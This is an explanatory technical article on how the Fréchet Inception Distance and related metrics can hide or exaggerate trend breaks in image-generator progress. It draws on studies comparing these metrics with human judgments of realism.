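# Why FID and similar image metrics can hide or exaggerate breaks in the progress of image generators

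## What FID computes and what counts as a trend break

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of computer-generated images is from a set of real ones, and a lower score is better. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, though the paper was mainly about how to train image generators. FID became the figure that researchers usually quote when they compare generators, which also makes it the obvious measure for charting the field's progress. Such a chart is often the main evidence that image generation improved smoothly through 2021 and 2022, or that it jumped. The chart can mislead, because a generator can get much better while its FID barely changes, and FID can also fall by several points with little change in the pictures.

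### The image generators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator uses the discriminator's output to learn to make images that pass as real. GANs date from 2014, and many variants followed.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it in each of many steps. In training, noise is added to real pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. Whoever runs the model can also set a guidance scale. Raising it makes the pictures follow the requested class or description more closely, but also makes them less varied.

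Text-to-image models take a written description, the prompt, and return a picture of it. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) traces the modern line of work to 2015 and the first GAN version to 2016. Five later models matter most for the argument about 2021 and 2022. DF-GAN (2020) is a GAN trained on a fairly small set of captioned photographs. OpenAI unveiled DALL·E in January 2021 and described it in a paper the following month. DALL·E represents a picture as a 32 × 32 grid of codes, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 12 billion parameters predicts those codes one after another from the caption. It is neither a GAN nor a diffusion model. OpenAI trained it on 250 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. GLIDE, from December 2021, is OpenAI's text-to-image diffusion model, with 3.5 billion parameters and a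 second network that enlarges its output. DALL·E 2, from OpenAI, and Imagen, from Google, are diffusion models from 2022.

"From GANs to diffusion" is therefore a slightly misleading label for the period. The large increase in training data came with DALL·E, before OpenAI used diffusion for text-to-image work. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) then used the same data as DALL·E and roughly the same training compute, so the step from DALL·E to GLIDE is much closer to a change of method alone.

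### From two sets of images to one number

Models that compute the probability of any given image can be compared by the probability they assign to real photographs not used in training. GANs don't compute this probability, so evaluators can only compare their samples with real images. FID is one way to do this.

FID relies on Inception-v3, a network that accepts images of only one size, so the first step is to shrink or enlarge every image to fit.

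Next, each picture is run through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet into 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. FID uses the 2,048 numbers that the network produces just before it outputs a class, and ignores the class itself. These numbers, called the Inception features, make each picture a point in a 2,048-dimensional space and each set of pictures a cloud of points.

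The third step summarises each cloud by its mean and covariance. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages, one for each feature. The covariance is a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together, with about 2.1 million distinct entries. The remaining steps use only these statistics, not the individual pictures. Heusel and colleagues calculated the statistics for real images from the whole training set and those for generated images from 50,000 samples.

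The last step computes the distance. Write m and C for the mean and covariance of the real images, and m′ and C′ for those of the generated ones:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2√(CC′))

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the centres of the two clouds. It grows when the generated images have, on average, too much or too little of some feature. The second term compares the size and shape of the clouds, and is zero if the two covariances are equal. In this term, √(CC′) is a matrix square root (the matrix that gives CC′ when multiplied by itself), and Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

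Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same exactly when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Polynomials of the features can serve as that family, but nobody can check all of them, so "for practical reasons" the team kept only the first two orders, which amount to the mean and the covariance. They then treated each cloud as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional bell curve, because it adds the least further structure of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. For two Gaussians, the formula gives the exact squared Fréchet (or Wasserstein-2) distance, which is the smallest average squared distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other.

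With a single feature, the covariance is just the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the second term becomes the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the generated images have mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1. The variances are 4 and 1, so the spread contributes 4 + 1 − 2√(4 × 1) = 1, which equals (2 − 1)². The FID is 2, half from the difference in means and half because the generated images vary too little.

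Because FID squares the gaps, steady progress towards the real images looks like a burst followed by a plateau when FID is plotted on a linear scale. If this generator closes both gaps in four equal steps, its FID falls from 2 to 1.125, 0.5, 0.125 and finally 0. The first step lowers FID by 0.875 and the last by only 0.125, although both close the gaps by the same amount.

### Why FID displaced the Inception Score

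The Inception Score, a predecessor of FID, uses the same Inception network. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) as an automatic substitute for human judgments. They had paid people online to tell generated pictures from real ones, but the results were inconsistent. Annotators who were told about their mistakes got better at spotting flaws, which made the same generator look worse. To compute the score, Inception assigns each generated picture a probability for every ImageNet class. The score is high when the network assigns a high probability to one class for each picture (a sign of a clear object) and the pictures together spread over many classes (a sign of variety). The formula is exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]), where p(y|x) is the class distribution for one picture, p(y) is the average of these distributions over all pictures, E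 is the average over the pictures, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With 1,000 classes, the score ranges from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better.

The Inception Score is calculated without any real images. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) uses a small example to show what can go wrong. Real data come in equal parts from two overlapping bell curves, one centred on −1 and the other on 1, and an ideal classifier estimates which curve a number came from. The best possible score goes to a generator that sends half its output to minus infinity and half to plus infinity, where the classifier can identify the curve with certainty. Numbers drawn evenly between −100 and 100 also score higher than the real data. The Fréchet distance here would be zero for the true distribution and infinite for the generator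 with the best Inception Score.

Barratt and Sharma also ran the same 50,000 small photographs through two implementations of Inception-v3 that had nearly identical accuracy on ImageNet. The Inception Scores were 9.74 and 10.85, a difference of over 11 per cent, which they considered large enough to account for the advances that papers were presenting as the state of the art. FID shares this fault because it depends on the same network.

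The 2017 paper's case for FID rests largely on tests with damaged photographs. Heusel and colleagues took CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and damaged it in six ways, each at increasing strength: random noise, blur, black rectangles, a whirlpool distortion, pixels flipped to black or white, and the replacement of up to three quarters of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with the strength of the damage in all six tests. They converted the Inception Score into a distance, so it should have risen too, but it wavered, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. The replacement test was perhaps slightly biased against the Inception Score, since adding pictures from a thousand ImageNet classes raises that score and so lowers the distance.

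This is good evidence that FID moves in the right direction when the damage is coarse. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that FID agrees with human judgment, because the "right" order in these tests came from the distortion settings, not from human judges. The tests also don't establish that FID can rank two good generators, or that a fall from 30 to 20 means as much as a fall from 20 to 10, and a chart of progress relies on both.

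Researchers still adopted FID, which was reasonable given the alternative, the Inception Score. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, attributes its adoption to its consistency with human inspection and its sensitivity to small changes such as slight blur. He adds that a generator that has memorised one picture for each ImageNet class earns a high Inception Score, whereas FID can detect the loss of variety within a class.

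### The zero-shot COCO protocol

For text-to-image models, researchers usually take the real images from COCO, Microsoft's dataset of everyday photographs with written captions. Until 2021, they usually trained a model on COCO's training photographs and scored it on the validation photographs, which the model had not seen. Ramesh and colleagues tested DALL·E without training it on COCO, which is what "zero-shot" means here. Researchers draw 30,000 captions from the validation set, generate a picture for each, and compute the FID between those pictures and the validation photographs.

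The two customs produce very different numbers. Nichol and colleagues kept them in separate columns, from which these rows come:

| Model | Year | FID after training on COCO | Zero-shot FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 2017 | 35.49 | |
| DM-GAN | 2019 | 32.64 | |
| DF-GAN | 2020 | 21.42 | |
| XMC-GAN | 2021 | 9.33 | |
| LAFITE | 2021 | 8.12 | 26.94 |
| DALL·E | 2021 | | about 28 |
| GLIDE | 2021 | | 12.24 |

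LAFITE, a GAN, appears in both columns, and its FID score is more than three times as high without COCO training. Merging the columns into one trend line makes GLIDE look like a step backwards from two GANs of the same year.

Even scores in the zero-shot column depend on choices the protocol leaves open. For DALL·E, Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 candidates per caption and used a separate network to pick the best match. Their FID improved as the number of candidates grew, up to about 32. Nichol and colleagues did not select among candidates for GLIDE, but they reported its score at the guidance scale that gave the lowest FID. Like the DALL·E team, they cropped the reference photographs to a square, whereas most earlier text-to-image work had squeezed them into one.

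A "zero-shot" COCO score can also come from a model that has trained on some COCO images. DALL·E's training data included about 21 per cent of the COCO validation images, though none of the captions. Removing those images from the reference set made no significant difference to DALL·E's FID and raised GLIDE's only from 12.24 to 12.89, which Nichol and colleagues attributed largely to the smaller reference set. The overlap therefore seems not to have improved either model's score much.

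Who does the measuring may matter more. Ramesh and colleagues scored DALL·E and three earlier models with the same code and found that DALL·E came within 2 FID points of the best. But in the GLIDE table, DALL·E trails DF-GAN, one of those three, by nearly 7.

### Breaks in a score and breaks in ability

A trend break is a step in a series much larger than the earlier rate of progress predicts. Identifying one requires a series measured the same way throughout, with enough earlier results to establish a rate. GLIDE cut the best score in the zero-shot column above by more than half, but the only earlier entries date from the same year, so there was no trend to break. In the other column, the score fell 14 points in about three years from AttnGAN to DF-GAN, then 12 points in about one year from DF-GAN to XMC-GAN. If the table contains a break, it is between DF-GAN and XMC-GAN, though how many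 years of earlier progress that step is worth depends on the scale and the starting point.

All of that concerns the score, which can break from its trend even if the models themselves took no unusual step, or stay on trend when they did.

Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) studied one of these failures under controlled conditions in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*. They used an existing model to generate 100,000 small images. The exact probability of each image under that model can be computed, so the true distribution was known, as it never is for photographs. They then trained new models of various sizes on these images and tracked both FID and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and each new model's distribution. After 15 to 20 passes through the data, the divergence was changing only slowly, while FID kept fluctuating. Among well-trained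 models, FID could shift significantly with no significant change in the divergence.

The team also compared how the two measures rank the models, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was 0.70, which means that FID reversed the order of roughly 15 per cent of the pairs. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the method requires models that can output probabilities, which excludes GANs and diffusion models. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that FID can show a visible step when the underlying model has hardly changed.

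FID can also hide a real advance. DALL·E's compression discards fine detail, so Ramesh and colleagues tested how much this hurt its score. They slightly blurred the COCO photographs and every model's pictures, then computed FID again. DALL·E had been no better than the best earlier model, but after the blurring it led by about 6 points. FID therefore shows either a standstill or a large step in early 2021, depending on whether fine texture is counted.

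Five parts of the measurement can hide or exaggerate a break in a trend. First, FID compares images using features that Inception-v3 learned in order to classify ImageNet images, and these may not match what people notice in a picture. Second, it reduces the comparison of two sets of images to a single distance. Third, the score depends on the measuring procedure, including resizing, the number of images and random seeds. Fourth, researchers use COCO photographs as the standard for what real images look like. Fifth, the formula doesn't include the prompt, so randomly shuffling all 30,000 pictures among the captions would leave the FID unchanged.

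## Image features taken from an ImageNet classifier

FID compares pictures only through their 2,048 Inception features. It treats two pictures as identical if their features are the same, even if they look different to a person, and its score can change because of differences that nobody would notice. A fall in FID therefore means better pictures only to the extent that the features capture what people notice.

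### From features to class scores

Inception-v3 scores each of the 1,000 classes with a weighted sum of the 2,048 features plus a constant, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the features until these sums separate the classes. The features can therefore discard any property that doesn't help with tasks like telling a seat belt from a bow tie, however obvious that property is to a person.

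*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) tested how close the features are to the class scores. The researchers computed FID twice for each of many training snapshots of StyleGAN2, a GAN from Nvidia, once from the features and once from the class scores. The two series correlated almost perfectly. The test covers only one type of generator, but it suggests that FID is close to a comparison of ImageNet classifications.

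The features also lose information about position. Just before the last stage, the network has a value for each feature in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid laid over the picture. It then averages each feature over the grid to produce the final 2,048 numbers. Feature sets that are known to match human judgments of similarity keep positions, but they contain about six million numbers per picture. Estimating the statistics of so many features would probably take an unrealistic number of pictures, so some loss may be unavoidable in such a metric.

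Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. A generator that renders a dog's fur well but misshapes its skull may therefore be penalized less by FID than a person would expect. DALL·E's gain in the blurring test is consistent with this.

ImageNet has no class for a person or a face. When Inception-v3 receives a portrait, it must still divide its probability among the 1,000 classes, and most of the probability goes to an object near the person or one that the picture resembles.

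### Which parts of a portrait affect FID

FID has no value for a single picture, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used an indirect method to find which parts of a picture affect it. They computed the usual statistics for 50,000 real portraits from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits used to train and test face generators, and for 49,999 portraits from StyleGAN2. Then they added one more generated portrait, recalculated FID, and computed how strongly it would respond to a small change in each feature at each cell of the grid. They averaged these sensitivities into one weight per feature and used the weights to combine the 2,048 grids into a single heatmap, which shows the regions where a change would affect FID most.

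Those regions were typically outside the face. They matched the area of the object that Inception-v3 gave as its most likely class, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. The average heatmap over 50,000 generated portraits also had more weight on the surroundings than on the face. Heatmaps for pictures of cats focused more on the cat because ImageNet has several cat classes, though background objects such as washbasins still had some influence.

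The team checked the heatmaps by adding noise to half of the pixels in each picture. FID rose more when the noise covered the half that the heatmap marked as important. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the heatmap analysis on other image collections. In pictures of bedrooms, the influential region was a single object. Even in ImageNet photographs, which the network was trained on, the region did not cover the whole picture.

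### How to cut FID by two thirds without better pictures

If FID depends so heavily on ImageNet classes, matching the classes of generated pictures to those of real ones should lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tried the simplest way of doing this. They counted how many of 50,000 real pictures had each class as Inception-v3's top prediction, then selected generated pictures to match those counts. FID fell by 8 to 11 per cent on all five datasets they tried, although the generator and the pictures it produced were unchanged.

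They then generated 250,000 portraits with StyleGAN2 and gave each one a weight. An optimiser adjusted the weights, but not the portraits, to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They used the weights as probabilities to draw a final set of 50,000, in which a portrait could appear more than once. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78.

To see whether the portraits had really improved, the team recomputed the Fréchet distance with features from three other networks:

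| Source of the features | Training of the network | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet classes | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV | ImageNet pictures without the classes | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | matching pictures with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

Distances in different rows are not on the same scale, so only the percentages are comparable. The fall is large for networks that learned the ImageNet classes and small for the others. The selection did not use ResNet-50, yet the ResNet-50 distance fell by more than a third, so the problem extends to ImageNet classifiers in general. The Kernel Inception Distance, a different distance computed on the Inception features, fell by 87.5 per cent, which suggests that the features cause the problem rather than the Fréchet formula.

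The portraits showed no clear improvement. The tenth with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest contained realistic and visibly broken faces in roughly equal proportions, so the optimiser had not just removed the failures. Small real gains remain possible, since on pictures of places the CLIP distance fell by 11 per cent while FID fell by 72 per cent. The CLIP check is also weaker than it looks, because the team used a small version of CLIP, and Stein and colleagues later found that its distances follow human judgments much less closely than those from a larger version. Still, if FID's fall of two thirds reflected better portraits, the improvement should be plain to anyone looking at them.

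For comparison, GLIDE's zero-shot FID on COCO was about 55 per cent below the best earlier entry. The portrait experiment shows that a drop of this size in FID alone can't prove that the pictures got better. GLIDE's pictures may still have improved, since the portraits come from a different dataset and procedure.

### Projected GANs

A model can get a similar advantage by accident. In 2021, Sauer and colleagues introduced Projected GANs, in which the discriminator receives each picture as features from a network already trained on ImageNet. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training became much faster, and FID improved greatly.

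Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected that part of the gain came from the shared training data. A discriminator sensitive to ImageNet classes may push the generator to reproduce the mix of seat belts and bow ties in the real portraits, which improves FID. They trained a version called Projected FastGAN on FFHQ and compared it with StyleGAN2 when the two had roughly the same FID and covered a similar range of faces. The Projected FastGAN faces were distorted much more often, and StyleGAN2's distance in CLIP features was about 40 per cent lower. In Sauer and colleagues' own study, human judges had also found the Projected FastGAN faces worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's.

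A chart of FID would show Projected GANs as a large advance in 2021. For faces, much of that advance existed only in the features, which shows how the choice of network can exaggerate a break.

### Forty-one generators and a thousand judges

Stein and colleagues compared FID with human judgment on a far larger scale. They generated about 100,000 pictures with each of 41 models, including GANs, diffusion models and transformers. Each model had trained on one of four datasets: CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten classes), ImageNet, FFHQ, or LSUN-Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms). The team excluded models trained on any other pictures, so that differences between models would reflect their design and not their data. This ruled out the large text-to-image models, so the study applies to the change from GANs to diffusion but not directly to DALL·E or GLIDE.

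Each of the 1,036 participants judged one generator. They saw 200 pictures one at a time, half real and half generated, and decided whether each was real. The human error rate is the share they got wrong. It would be 50 per cent for a generator whose pictures nobody could tell from photographs, so a higher rate means more realistic pictures. At least 25 people judged each generator, and the study collected over 207,000 responses in total. Preference studies of text-to-image models instead ask people to choose between two generated pictures, and a model's rating depends on which models take part.

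Participants first did 40 practice trials and saw the right answer after every picture. Such feedback had affected the results of Salimans and colleagues, but here every participant received it, and in preliminary trials the error rate did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the test. Any remaining effect of learning should therefore be similar for all 41 generators.

Diffusion models were the most realistic type on CIFAR10, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom. On FFHQ they were level with GANs, though the study included only one diffusion model for faces. FID often put them in a different order. These rows, with FIDs that the team measured itself, come from two of the datasets:

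| Dataset | Model | Year | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BigGAN | 2019 | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| ImageNet | ADM, guided, with upsampling | 2021 | diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | 2022 | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 | 2022 | diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | StyleGAN | 2019 | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | DDPM | 2020 | diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% |
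| LSUN-Bedroom | iDDPM | 2021 | diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | ADM | 2021 | diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Projected GAN | 2021 | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |

On ImageNet, FID improves from each model to the next, so a chart of it would show steady progress from 2019 to 2022, with no jump for diffusion models. The human error rate, however, jumps by 11 points with ADM, drops back to the 2019 level with StyleGAN-XL and jumps again with DiT-XL-2. FID also hid a break in the bedroom rows. The best FID went from 2.65 in 2019 to 2.20 in 2021, which looks like the last small gains on a nearly solved problem. Over the same two years, the highest human error rate rose from 21.7 to 38.7 per cent, closing 60 per cent of the gap between StyleGAN and the 50 per cent expected from guessing. DDPM, the first diffusion model in the bedroom rows, has a worse FID than StyleGAN, although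 people found its images more realistic.

New judges confirmed the Projected GAN result on faces. Projected GAN had a better FID than StyleGAN2-ada, a variant of StyleGAN2 (3.46 against 5.30), but its human error rate was only 12 per cent, against 21.5 per cent for StyleGAN2-ada.

### Could FID be right and the judges wrong?

The human error rate measures only realism, while FID also depends on variety, so the GANs might have deserved their better FIDs if their pictures were more varied. Stein and colleagues checked this within each ImageNet class using the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different pictures a set contains. GigaGAN, a GAN, produced less varied pictures than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than several of them. This evidence suggests that variety doesn't explain the disagreement.

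Judges might also take an unusual picture for a fake one, which would penalise the more varied models. When the team tested this on real photographs from ImageNet and FFHQ, people were no more likely to call a rare photograph fake than a common one. LSUN-Bedroom showed a weak link between rarity and being called fake, but it came from a few computer-rendered rooms included by mistake, and it disappeared when the team removed the 6 per cent of real pictures that looked most fake.

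The sampling settings gave the ImageNet diffusion models some advantage in realism. The team ran them at the guidance scale their makers had reported, but left off truncation, a GAN setting that makes pictures more realistic and less varied. This advantage can't account for the whole gap, because ADM without guidance still had an error rate of 26.6 per cent, far above those of BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL, even though its FID of 11.84 was much worse than theirs. The gap was even wider for the bedroom pictures, which have no classes to guide towards.

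### DINOv2 as a replacement

Stein and colleagues propose keeping the Fréchet formula and changing the network. They compared nine sources of features and recommended DINOv2, which learned from 142 million pictures without class labels. Roughly, it learns to give matching outputs for two different views of the same picture. Its heatmaps cover the main objects and the overall structure of the picture. Others have proposed combining CLIP features with a kernel distance.

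In this comparison, Inception-v3's problems seem to come more from its training on class labels than from its age. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet, had similarly narrow heatmaps. MAE, which learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, gave distances that followed human judgment much better. But SwAV also trained on ImageNet without labels and did poorly, so dropping the labels isn't enough.

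Stein and colleagues present their correlations as charts. Their published scores give the following values, where −1 would mean that the human error rate rises in a perfectly straight line as the distance falls:

| Dataset | Number of models | FID and human error rate | DINOv2 distance and human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 13 | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | +0.37 | −0.77 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | −0.13 | −0.92 |
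| FFHQ | 9 | −0.60 | −0.45 |

On CIFAR10, both FID and the DINOv2 distance predict realism, partly because the models range from very poor to excellent. On ImageNet and the bedroom images, the DINOv2 distance predicts realism well, but FID does not. FID's positive correlation with realism on ImageNet depends on one model, a version of DiT-XL-2 with strong guidance. Without that model, the correlation is about zero.

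Faces are an exception to the paper's claim that DINOv2 solves the discrepancy with human judges. On FFHQ, DINOv2's correlation with their judgments is weak and no better than FID's. FID's correlation of −0.60 depends heavily on one model, which had both the worst FID and the least realistic faces, and weakens to −0.24 without it. With only nine models, neither value is statistically reliable.

The DINOv2 distance gives more weight to realism, as the team notes. When they raised the guidance scale of DiT-XL-2 from 1.5 to 4, people found the pictures more realistic, but the variety within each class fell by more than half. FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, the worst of the 11 ImageNet models, while the DINOv2 distance rose only from 79 to 99, which was still second best. Whether this makes the DINOv2 distance a better measure than FID depends on how much a chart of progress should count variety.

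The team also chose DINOv2 after comparing nine networks on the same 41 generators and judgments, so the winner will tend to look somewhat better on that data than on new data.

### What later work adds

Researchers have since adopted the DINOv2 distance, but this adds no new evidence that it matches human judgment. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports it next to FID, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) repeats the recommendation. Both rely on Stein and colleagues for the link to human judgment. *GPIC* (2026), which introduces a large image collection, uses DINOv2 by default and finds that the score depends on the version of the network. Most versions with "registers", extra inputs from a newer design, give consistently lower scores. The generators rank in much the same order with each version,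 so a chart can use any version as long as it uses the same one throughout.

Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against Inception features in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. They trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance, which researchers had long thought impractical because FID needs tens of thousands of pictures and a training step can handle only about a thousand. The team kept running statistics over many recent pictures but adjusted the generator using only the current batch. A generator that makes each picture in a single step reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet when trained this way on Inception features. Real ImageNet photographs outside the reference set score 1.68. By FID, the generated pictures are therefore closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs are, although people can still easily tell generated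 pictures from real ones.

Yang and colleagues also trained generators on features from newer networks and found that the pictures looked better while FID got worse. This supports replacing Inception-v3, but they use six networks, including Inception-v3 and DINOv2, rather than a single replacement. They divide each network's distance by the distance for real validation photographs and average the results. A generator that matched the validation photographs would score 1, and their best one scores 1.89. *AdvFD* (2026), on a related training method, uses the same six networks. Any single replacement calls for caution, because if generators can be trained directly on Inception features, they can also be trained on DINOv2 features, and a low DINOv2 distance would then be as doubtful as a low FID is now.

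*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that new features don't solve every problem with FID. Lee and Kim split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up to the total. They compared pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image diffusion model, with COCO photographs, and found that one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24 per cent of FID. By matching the directions with descriptions in CLIP, they identified this one as the contrast between cluttered scenes and simple pictures of one object. The generated pictures were, on average, simpler than COCO's.

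With DINOv2 features, the largest direction had a similar meaning and accounted for 14 per cent of the distance. It matched the description less closely, but the generated pictures differed from the photographs by 2.2 standard deviations along that direction, compared with 0.69 for Inception. The DINOv2 features are therefore also sensitive to the same difference in composition, which isn't necessarily a difference in quality. ImageNet classes have a small effect here too. The third-largest direction in the Inception features corresponds to a group of foods that includes Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito, and contributes 2.5 per cent of FID.

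### Where FID remains dependable

FID is still useful in the laboratory. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that a high FID reliably reveals a failed training run and that FID is highly dependable for following a run as it converges. They also say that when a small change to a model lowers its FID, the pictures generally look better. They base this on conversations with people who have trained over 10,000 generators, not on an experiment, but it is plausible because two versions of one model probably reproduce the seat belts and bow ties about equally well, so comparing their scores cancels most of the error.

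The bedroom models give some support to using FID to compare closely related models. FID and human judges agree on the order of DDPM, iDDPM and ADM, which are successive developments of one design. But there are exceptions even within a single model. Lee and Kim report that more denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 improve its score on ImageReward, an automatic measure of picture quality, but also raise its FID on COCO, which counts as a worse result. Two thirds of the FID increase comes from the feature direction that separates cluttered scenes from simple ones.

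Errors are much less likely to cancel when the models come from different families. A GAN's discriminator may have been trained on ImageNet, while a diffusion model has no discriminator, and the two can differ in how well they reproduce the properties that Inception-v3 detects. ADM and Projected GAN, both from 2021, differ by 0.03 in FID on bedrooms, yet people misjudged 39 per cent of the pictures in the ADM test and 14 per cent in the Projected GAN test. Claims of a trend break usually rest on comparing a new family of models with the one it replaced, and Inception features are least reliable for such comparisons.

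## Reducing two sets of images to one distance

FID would lose information even if Inception-v3's features were perfect, because it compares only the mean and covariance of the two sets of features and ignores any other difference between them. It also combines two faults, unrealistic pictures and too little variety, into one number. A generator's FID can therefore fall without its pictures becoming more realistic, and two generators with the same FID can have opposite faults.

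### What the mean and covariance leave out

*Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first problem with a simple two-dimensional experiment. The reference is a round bell curve centred on the origin, with variance σ² in each direction. The second distribution is an equal mix of four bell curves, centred at a distance λ to the right of, left of, above and below the origin. When λ is zero, the two distributions are identical. The experiment then moves the four clusters outwards and shrinks each one just enough to keep the overall variance constant. The spacing of the centres contributes λ²/2 to the variance in each direction, so each cluster must have a variance of σ² − λ²/2. When λ reaches about 1.4σ, the clusters have shrunk to points.

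The overall mean and covariance stayed the same at all seven stages of the experiment, so the Fréchet distance was always zero. If the points stood for pictures, a generator that could make only four kinds of picture would get a perfect score against a reference set that varies smoothly.

FID's formula is exact only when both sets of image features follow Gaussian distributions. For other distributions, the true Fréchet distance can be larger than the formula's result but never smaller. A generator that matches the mean and covariance of the real images' features will therefore get an FID of zero, even if the two sets differ in other ways.

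Inception features are far from a bell curve. The network has to separate 1,000 classes, so its features should form at least 1,000 clusters. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard tests on the features of 30,000 COCO photographs, and all three rejected the bell curve. Tests on so many photographs detect even trivial departures, but this departure was not trivial, since one test statistic lay 19,023 standard deviations from its expected value. CLIP features failed the same tests. These results show that generated images could differ from photographs in many ways that FID misses, but they don't prove that images from real generators do.

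### Noise with a better FID than photographs

Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, used this limit to make noise images that score better than real photographs. Chen started with 512 small images of random noise and repeatedly adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The resulting images still look like noise, but their FID against the photographs was 24.7, while a separate set of 512 real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better). In the same experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

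Both comparisons are weaker evidence against the metric than they seem. The distance between two sets of real photographs should be nearly zero, and it is as high as 58.6 only because 512 pictures are far too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features. Chen also fitted the noise to the same photographs used as the reference, so the noise could copy the random quirks of that sample, which an independent set of photographs cannot do.

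Another of Chen's experiments avoids this objection. It uses artificial feature vectors drawn from a fixed two-peaked distribution with the same mean and covariance as the features of CIFAR-10 photographs. With 2,000 vectors, their FID was 24.5, compared with 24.3 for a second set of real features. With 25,000, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. More data lowered both scores but did not separate them, although Chen's own statistical test distinguished the two distributions in all 20 trials with only 2,000 vectors. However, the artificial vectors did not come from generated images.

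Chen also proves that the limit is general, because any distribution with some spread shares its mean and covariance with at least one other distribution. One such distribution is the bell curve with the same mean and covariance. If the original is already that bell curve, another is a set of points in which each point lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, in either direction, along every main axis. The proof holds for features from any network, so replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 doesn't fix the problem if the Fréchet formula stays the same.

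Matching the moments of a reference set as closely as Chen did takes deliberate effort. Researchers don't train ordinary generators on FID, but they do use it to select models and settings. Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance, and these reached a better FID than real photographs.

### Comparing pictures in pairs

A kernel distance avoids the summary and compares pictures in pairs. The kernel k is a function that gives the closeness of two pictures in feature space. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

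k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when the two pictures have identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number σ, called the bandwidth, determines how quickly it falls. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) combines three averages of this closeness:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are real pictures drawn at random, y and y′ are generated ones, and E is the average over many draws. The formula adds the average closeness within each set and subtracts twice the average closeness between the sets. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only in that case.

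An example with one feature shows how MMD differs from FID. Suppose the feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in real pictures. In generated pictures, it is 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both sets have mean 0 and variance 1, so their FID is 0. With σ = 1, the average closeness is 0.568 within the real set, 0.645 within the generated set and 0.532 between them, so MMD² is about 0.15. In the experiment with four clusters, the MMD, reported as the formula's result multiplied by 1,000, rose at every stage, from 0 to 244.9.

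The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is an MMD on Inception features, usually with a cubic polynomial kernel. With that kernel, it compares only averages of products of up to three features, so it is zero for any two distributions that agree on those averages. Chen's noise also had a slightly better KID than real photographs.

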